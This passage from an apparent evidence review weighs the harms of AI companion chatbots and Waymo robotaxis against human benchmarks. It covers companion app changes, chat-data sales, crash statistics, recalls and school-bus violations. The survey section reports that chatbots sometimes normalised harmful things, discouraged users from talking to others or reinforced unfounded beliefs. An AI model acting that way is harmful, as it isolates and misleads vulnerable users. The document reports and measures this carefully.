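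On average, random assignment removes both reverse causation and selection at the outset, including selection on causes that nobody measured. One very large trial supports the worry about AI companions more strongly than any of these follow-up studies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial assigned half of 12,365 French adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, and that this half ended up lonelier and spent less time with friends and family than the rest.

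### When a company changes or closes a companion

A company can alter or switch off every copy of an AI companion at once. This harm has no close counterpart in human relationships, since friends move away and therapists retire at different times.

In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. People who had treated their Replika as a romantic partner found that it now changed the subject. Many complained that it had become cold or seemed like somebody else, and moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide helplines. The following month Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

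De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in a 2024 working paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn the old companion and value the new one less. The review *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes similar distress in interview studies of people whose chatbots changed or disappeared, but notes that such studies can't show how common the distress is.

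The Replika change also complicates the Aalto results. Yuan and colleagues found their users through forum posts from January 2023 onwards, so some of them may have been in their first year with a companion when Replika changed. Part of the increase in sad and lonely language could come from losing a companion rather than having one.

A company may have good reasons for such a change, like fixing a dangerous response. But users have no say in the decision, and Luka partially reversed its change, which suggests it had underestimated the effect on them.

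When a chatbot company goes bankrupt, its data can be among the assets it sells. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion and facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

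About 80% of the donated chat sessions that Zhang and colleagues analysed included requests for emotional or social support, and 68% included romantic or intimate role-play. The donors were willing to show their chats to researchers, so chats from people who didn't donate may well be more private.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed court approval. The company promised in its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If that holds, most adults will keep their companions, but a company they never chose will hold what they confided. This risk differs in scale from a friend betraying a secret, because one sale can transfer the secrets of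 millions of people.

### The human harms that users say they avoid

People who confide in a chatbot often have reasons to be wary of confiding in other people. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that being admitted to hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's. Another expected that people would want them to be useful in return for emotional support. The AI companion users whom the Aalto team interviewed also valued a listener that never judged them and was always available.

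These are mostly fears, and a harm counts as removed only if it would otherwise have happened. Some of these harms would have, because people do gossip, lose patience and use confessions against someone later. Someone who has been through that isn't irrational to fear it again. But none of the follow-up studies counted how often it happens to people without a companion, so nobody can weigh the harm avoided against any harm the companion causes.

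It is also unclear whether friends benefit from being spared. A friend who never hears about the panic attacks has less to worry about but also no chance to help. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the Aalto researchers, argues that constant support from a companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", so that over time people stop reaching out.

Chatbots do some of the same harm as bad friends. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that a chatbot had at least once normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 67% among people with active suicidal thoughts and 44% among the rest. People who used AI more often for support were no more likely to report any of these, so heavier use by the most distressed doesn't explain the difference. Still, 75% found their conversations helpful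 often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as everyone else.

A chatbot's suggestions may affect whether its user talks to anyone else. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, while suggestions to seek professional help had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People who were already willing to call a friend may have steered the chatbot toward that suggestion. But Dunn describes an experiment in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it with the real person, so a chatbot can sometimes prompt people to have conversations they were avoiding.

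## Crash and insurance rates of driverless cars

Police and insurers have counted car crashes for decades, so researchers can estimate how much harm human drivers would have done over the miles that driverless cars have covered. Nearly all the useful evidence on driverless operation comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta with no human driver.

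### How researchers build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is the rate of harm when people do the same task under conditions matched as closely as the data allow. For driving, it is the number of crashes per mile, and it can be wrong in several ways.

One mistake in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company reports each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost 80% worse if its rate were compared with the rate of crashes.

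The miles being compared also have to be similar. Waymo's researchers use human crash and mileage data from the counties where its robotaxis work, keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways, where the robotaxis have driven relatively little. They give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be badly wrong for at least one of the two cities.

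The hardest part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers is that their crashes are reported under different rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold ($1,000 in California and Texas), and many don't report even those crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes.

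Researchers can correct for unreported human crashes by raising the human count. If police learn of 68 of every 100 injury crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the estimated true rate, which is 47% higher. Waymo makes this adjustment for injury crashes. Researchers can instead lower the robotaxi count by including only police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them.

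Neither method produces a perfect match. Mileage data rarely include the time of day and don't show which drivers were drunk. The benchmark therefore includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it without driving as well as a sober, attentive person.

### The insurance institute's study

The best outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often filed several reports on one crash, so removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge,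 which left 736.

Three researchers read all 736 incident descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. At least two had to agree on each answer, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of the Waymo cars had no human driver.

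Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, based on 222 billion miles of driving. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
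|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. It is not evidence that Waymo did worse there. The San Francisco figure probably understates the improvement, because the human data include Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the denser city. Waymo's miles were also split differently among the cities than the human drivers' miles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67%, almost the same as without the adjustment.

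The comparison depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, and the researchers judged 308 of them too minor to report, leaving 64. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 reportable crashes. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308. If they had counted only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate.

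Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they rejected. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes rather than too few, but this isn't clear. The 16% of the large rejected group is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with some police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. However, police may well be more likely to come for a stranded robotaxi than for two drivers exchanging phone numbers.

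Jang (2026) repeated the exercise in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using an AI model to apply a similar written standard to the federal reports. Jang found 26.8% of them reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% at IIHS. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, Waymo would have about 79 crashes and a rate 61% below the human rate.

Waymo reports its own mileage, and nobody outside the company can fully check it. But its true crash rate would be as high as that of human drivers only if it had overstated its mileage threefold.

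The study's most impressive figure, that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, is based on just 14 crashes. Counting seven others with an unknown level of injury would reduce the difference to 72%. Also, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 28% of reportable driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones, but the driverless share was 44% when the car was occupied. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of that gap. Exposing fewer people to crashes is still a benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving.

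### Waymo's studies and the insurance claims

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's own peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. It sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers. No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

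Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected. In Austin, where Waymo has now driven 21 million miles, injury crashes were 84% less common than expected of human drivers, which suggests that the IIHS result there was due to chance.

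San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three larger samples in the IIHS study but the largest in Waymo's data, at 90%. Much of the difference comes from the human crash rate used as the benchmark. IIHS puts the human rate of injury crashes in the city at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71 after correcting for unreported crashes and giving more weight to the busiest districts. Both corrections are reasonable, but the exact percentage isn't very reliable.

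A harsher test compares Waymo's injury rate across all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, with the IIHS rate for human drivers, 1.49. Waymo's figure includes every alleged injury, however slight, while the human figure includes only crashes that police recorded. The years and the mix of cities also differ. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, so its advantage doesn't depend on the benchmark it chose.

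Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% less common with Waymo, the same reduction as for injury crashes. Airbag counts don't depend on anyone deciding whether a sore neck is an injury. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re studied third-party liability claims, in which other people seek compensation for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, property-damage claims were 88% less common than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% less common. According to the Waymo summary that Human Progress reposted, there were nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Both injury claims were still open. Because there were only two,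 the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as about 72%.

The newer age of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference in claims. The claims study, Waymo (2024), also compared them with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo's claims were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injury.

| Who did the study | Driverless miles | What they counted | Compared with human drivers |
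|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, at IIHS | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues, for Waymo | 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% fewer |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% fewer |

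These results don't independently confirm one another, because they all use Waymo's mileage and cover overlapping periods. Only the IIHS researchers had no stake in the result. But the claims data come from people seeking money from Waymo, who had a strong reason to come forward.

Growth in traffic could still cancel out a lower rate. By the break-even rule, an 82% reduction would disappear if robotaxis drove more than 5.6 miles, including empty miles between passengers, for each human-driven mile they replaced. With the 68% reduction that IIHS found, the limit is 3.1 miles.

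### Do other drivers crash into them instead?

A robotaxi could have a good record even if its driving makes other people crash. If it brakes hard for no obvious reason, the car behind may run into it, and the police will probably blame the driver behind. Liability claims would mostly not reflect this relocated harm either, because the blame would fall on the other driver.

Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, or nearly half, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. That share could be higher simply because other kinds of crash have become rarer, so the relevant measure is how often other vehicles hit a robotaxi from behind per mile.

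The IIHS study found that in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 0.26 times per million miles, 40% less than the 0.43 for human-driven cars. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Since both rates were lower, the study suggests that robotaxis did not merely swap hitting others for being hit.

The 40% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. The confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the true rate may not have fallen at all, but a large increase is very unlikely.

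Waymo's newer data suggest that the rate of being hit from behind may be closer to unchanged. Its benchmark predicts 169 rear-end injury crashes, counting both striking and struck cars, so the benchmark car would be struck in about 85 of them. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes. If the Waymo was the striking car in a tenth of those, in line with Jang's findings, other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind in about 79. That is 7% fewer than expected, well within the range of chance. The estimate is rough because crashes with three or more vehicles don't divide neatly into one striking car and one struck car.

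Robotaxis almost never rear-end other vehicles, and other drivers rear-end them about as often as they rear-end anyone else, or somewhat less. Replacing human drivers therefore seems to have removed the harm from rear-ending others rather than shifted it to crashes in which the robotaxi is hit from behind.

Jang's study can't settle this alone, because it has no mileage data. It covers all companies and compares who hit whom in the more serious rear-end crashes. In these crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them, compared with 1 for human drivers. The low ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely hit anyone or that other drivers hit them unusually often. Jang looked for signs of the second explanation and found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still when hit from behind, though this doesn't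 directly measure hard braking.

Jang also found a reason to be wary of any study that relies on the companies' own written reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. After reading the companies' descriptions, the AI model classified only seven of these crashes that way, even though it was instructed to use the points of contact alone. Human readers may do better, but the IIHS researchers used the same kind of descriptions to decide who had hit whom. Jang based the 0.12 ratio on the recorded contacts, so it is a useful check on the IIHS result.

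None of these comparisons fully covers crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi, such as when it stops in a strange place and a car swerves around it and hits another. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its rates because police databases also leave out vehicles that made no contact, and human drivers cause crashes this way too. That makes the comparison fair, but the harm from these crashes still isn't counted. Boing Boing (2025) describes a local television investigation in Arizona that found at least one such crash, in Chandler, apparently caused by a Waymo. One case doesn't show whether robotaxis cause such crashes more often than human drivers do.

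### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

People outside cars are most at risk if driverless cars relocate harm, but the IIHS sample is too small to support many conclusions about them. In the table, a ratio below 1 means driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

| | IIHS: Waymo crashes | IIHS: ratio to human rate (95% interval) | Waymo: injury crashes | Waymo: expected with human drivers |
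|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 | 43 |

All three intervals include 1. The cyclist ratio is based on only three crashes, compared with about two and a half expected for human drivers.

Waymo's longer record is much more informative. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes using a national average for all injury crashes, which may not suit cyclists in San Francisco. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 63 pedestrian crashes, 44 cyclist crashes and 29 motorcycle crashes. The reductions would then be 89%, 80% and 73%, which are still far too large for the correction to explain.

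It would be better if somebody outside Waymo repeated the analysis on the longer record. The crash reports are public, and Waymo publishes its mileage and benchmark files, so anyone with the time could do it. The evidence so far indicates that people outside the car benefit too, and there is no sign that passengers have become safer at their expense.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

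Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles is weak evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, because fatal crashes are rare. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none.

The rule of three, which gave the limits for chatbot trials with no serious adverse events, also gives the distance needed. If the rate of fatal crashes is *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). That falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, so a fleet with no fatal crashes needs

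*m* = 3/*r* = 3 × 45 million ≈ 136 million miles

before anyone can be 95% confident that its rate is below the human one. Each fatal crash along the way raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |
| 4 | 415 million |

Waymo's driverless cars had been in three fatal crashes by the end of August 2026, according to a law firm's review of federal files, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026).

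The first happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped in a line of traffic when a speeding vehicle hit another vehicle, which then hit the Waymo from behind. The crash killed one person in another car and injured seven, NBC Bay Area reported.

An 18-year-old motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. Waymo's federal report, which Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713* reproduces, says the Waymo car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. The motorcycle hit the car's left rear corner. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) says that a Chevrolet Camaro struck the rider seconds later and that its driver left the scene.

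In Dallas on August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a man crossing the street outside a crosswalk, throwing him into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had been travelling at about 24 mph and, according to the company, had slowed to about 5 mph when it touched him. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that police said nobody was at fault.

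These accounts don't show that a Waymo caused a death. The Tempe crash is the least clear because the first collision was with the Waymo, although a careful human driver would also have slowed for the pedestrian. All three crashes still belong in the count, because the human figure includes every driver involved in a fatal crash, and many of them did nothing wrong either.

Waymo's data covers 271.3 million miles through June and excludes Dallas, so it includes only the first two crashes. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths.

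The fatal-crash rate is probably lower, mainly because serious crashes of all kinds are much rarer. Waymo also reports that when it simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. This is weak evidence, because a company's simulation of its own product can leave out anything its engineers didn't think of.

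Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to settle the matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's mileage at 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the company added about 100 million miles in six months. At that pace, it would have passed 352 million miles, the number required with three fatal crashes, around the end of November 2026. But in mid-November, Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a crash involving two Waymo cars had left one person with life-threatening injuries. A fourth fatal crash would raise the requirement to 415 million miles.

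### Other companies and cars that need a driver

All of this is about one company's cars, mostly on city streets in places with little snow. Other robotaxi companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

The record of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, is a good reason not to assume that other companies' driverless cars match Waymo's. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, 38 of them in 2023. It stopped driverless service that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found about three-quarters of a million miles for Cruise in San Francisco, with a crash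 rate well above those of Waymo and human ride-hail drivers. That is a short record from an early version of the software, but that version was carrying passengers in 2023.

Unlike driverless cars, most cars that ordinary people can buy still need a human driver. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment (Level 2 automation). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the system too much. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring impossible, and these drivers have no special training for it.

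Results so far for partial automation, which needs a supervising driver, are much less encouraging than Waymo's. In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. The same year, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which is also partial automation. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Determining whether Autopilot raised or lowered the death rate would also require the number of miles driven with it and without it on similar roads.

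## Recalls, investigations and costs that driverless crash rates do not count

If a robotaxi drives past a school bus while children are getting off and hits nobody, its crash rate stays the same. Waymo could therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still have faults that endanger children or hold up ambulances. Because a crash rate measures harm per mile, it also doesn't show how many miles the cars add to the roads or who loses work because of them.

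### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street, steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away along its other side. The agency opened an investigation on October 17, after media reports of the incident. It knew of only that one case but thought earlier cases were likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

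The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during the hours when the district had asked it to, and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the path, breaking the law that protects the bus's passengers.

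All 3,067 driverless cars had a software fault that could make them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's engineers identified it in October, and the company installed new software on every car between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10, reporting 12 citations and no collisions. In Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, the company said it believed the update had meaningfully improved performance.

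But the violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 by late January 2026, and that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry.

One of the January cases had a different cause, an error by a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

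On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

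The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after, incidents would have fallen from 20 a month to about 5. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it.

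The US association of state school-transport directors estimated that drivers illegally passed stopped school buses more than 43 million times in the 2022–23 school year. These passes kill at most a few dozen children a year, or fewer than one for every million passes. A few dozen passes by Waymo cars would therefore probably kill nobody, even if the cars were no more careful than people. Finding out whether robotaxis do better would require comparing violations per stopped bus encountered. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

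### One bad driver and one bad program

Police can ticket a bad human driver and a court can take away the licence, but these penalties address only that driver, whereas one software repair can in principle correct a shared fault in every driverless car that has it.

Travis Pickford, an assistant police chief for the Austin school district, complained in late 2025 that Waymo seemed to learn less than people do, since about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a stopped school bus don't get a second ticket. The comparison is a little unfair because Waymo's software encounters stopped buses in several cities every school day. One driver may come across only a few in a year, and could easily avoid a second ticket without having learned anything from the first.

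Still, the school bus case shows the limits of fixing every car with the same software update. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But an update removes only the causes that engineers have found and fixed, and a car can illegally pass a school bus for several reasons. The November 2025 update could not have stopped a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer in January. If Waymo is right that citations stopped in March, it may have largely solved the problem, but months later than its recall report implied.

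Updates can also spread new faults. Waymo says its cars didn't have this problem with school buses until the August release. A person who has stopped properly for school buses for years is unlikely to forget how overnight, and thousands of people are even less likely to do so in the same month.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's cars also repeated a mistake on freeways. In April 2026, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix. On May 18, another seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The seven Bay Area cars made the same mistake on the same day, which is a clear example of a shared failure.

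*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote of feeling "utterly helpless" and whose Waymo had driven through cones and away from the police. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. Bay Area freeway rides resumed around the end of July.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. Early that month, a Waymo also tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

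California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present, despite corrections made after May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it paused freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it offered them, as *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports.

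On November 20 Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not always stay stopped when police directing traffic by hand at intersections told them to. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault when it filed that recall. At the end of November it was still working on the freeway fault and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but has given no date.

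Crashes in American work zones kill around 900 people a year, and nearly all of these crashes involve human drivers, so human driving is not a safe alternative. But there is no national record of human drivers who enter a closed lane without hitting anything, so Waymo's 11 recent cases cannot be compared with a human rate.

The restriction could also relocate some risk, because robotaxis that can't use the freeway take city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's record on those streets is good, so the added risk is probably worth accepting to keep its cars away from construction crews until the software works.

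Waymo has faced the same choice in bad weather between repairing a fault and avoiding the situation where it occurs. In May 2026 it filed a recall because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Fire engines, buses and power cuts

In August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work that year. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked fire engines and come close to running over hoses. The city's transport agencies had earlier told state regulators about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022, mostly on streets used by public transport.

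These figures show that the problem was real, but they are poor measures of harm. They depend on someone noticing and reporting each incident, and they don't show how many minutes a crew lost or whether a patient suffered. Human drivers block fire engines too, and fire departments don't usually report it. But a firefighter can shout at a human driver to move, whereas with an empty robotaxi the firefighter may have to wait for someone at the company to answer.

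California has since tried to shorten that wait. Under rules it approved in April 2026, companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also cite the company for a car's traffic violations. If the two-minute rule works, robotaxis will have an advantage over human drivers at a large fire, because officials will be able to clear a whole fleet from a neighbourhood with one electronic message.

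Many cars in a fleet can also stall at once. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed overloaded phone networks near a music festival. A much larger stall happened on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, Waymo cars stopped at intersections, and Waymo suspended service that evening.

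Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that responses were delayed.

Suppose, for example, that 50 assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 3,000 in total. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, two-thirds of that capacity is idle. If a power cut makes each car send ten, 7,000 of the 10,000 requests are still unanswered after an hour, and the waiting cars block other traffic, including emergency vehicles. The company could hire enough assistants for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on ordinary days. Programming the cars to cross without requesting help is cheaper but removes a human check, although the January school bus case suggests that losing this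 check may not always matter much.

### The Cruise dragging

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 miles an hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is usually sensible but was terrible in this case. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

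That is probably right about an attentive driver, but the human driver who first hit the woman fled the scene. Hit-and-run crashes kill more than 2,000 Americans a year. Replacing human drivers removes the motive to flee but adds the risk that a car won't detect a person underneath it.

Cruise updated its software and recalled 950 cars. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven. Testing can easily miss a fault this rare for years, but a large fleet will still encounter it.

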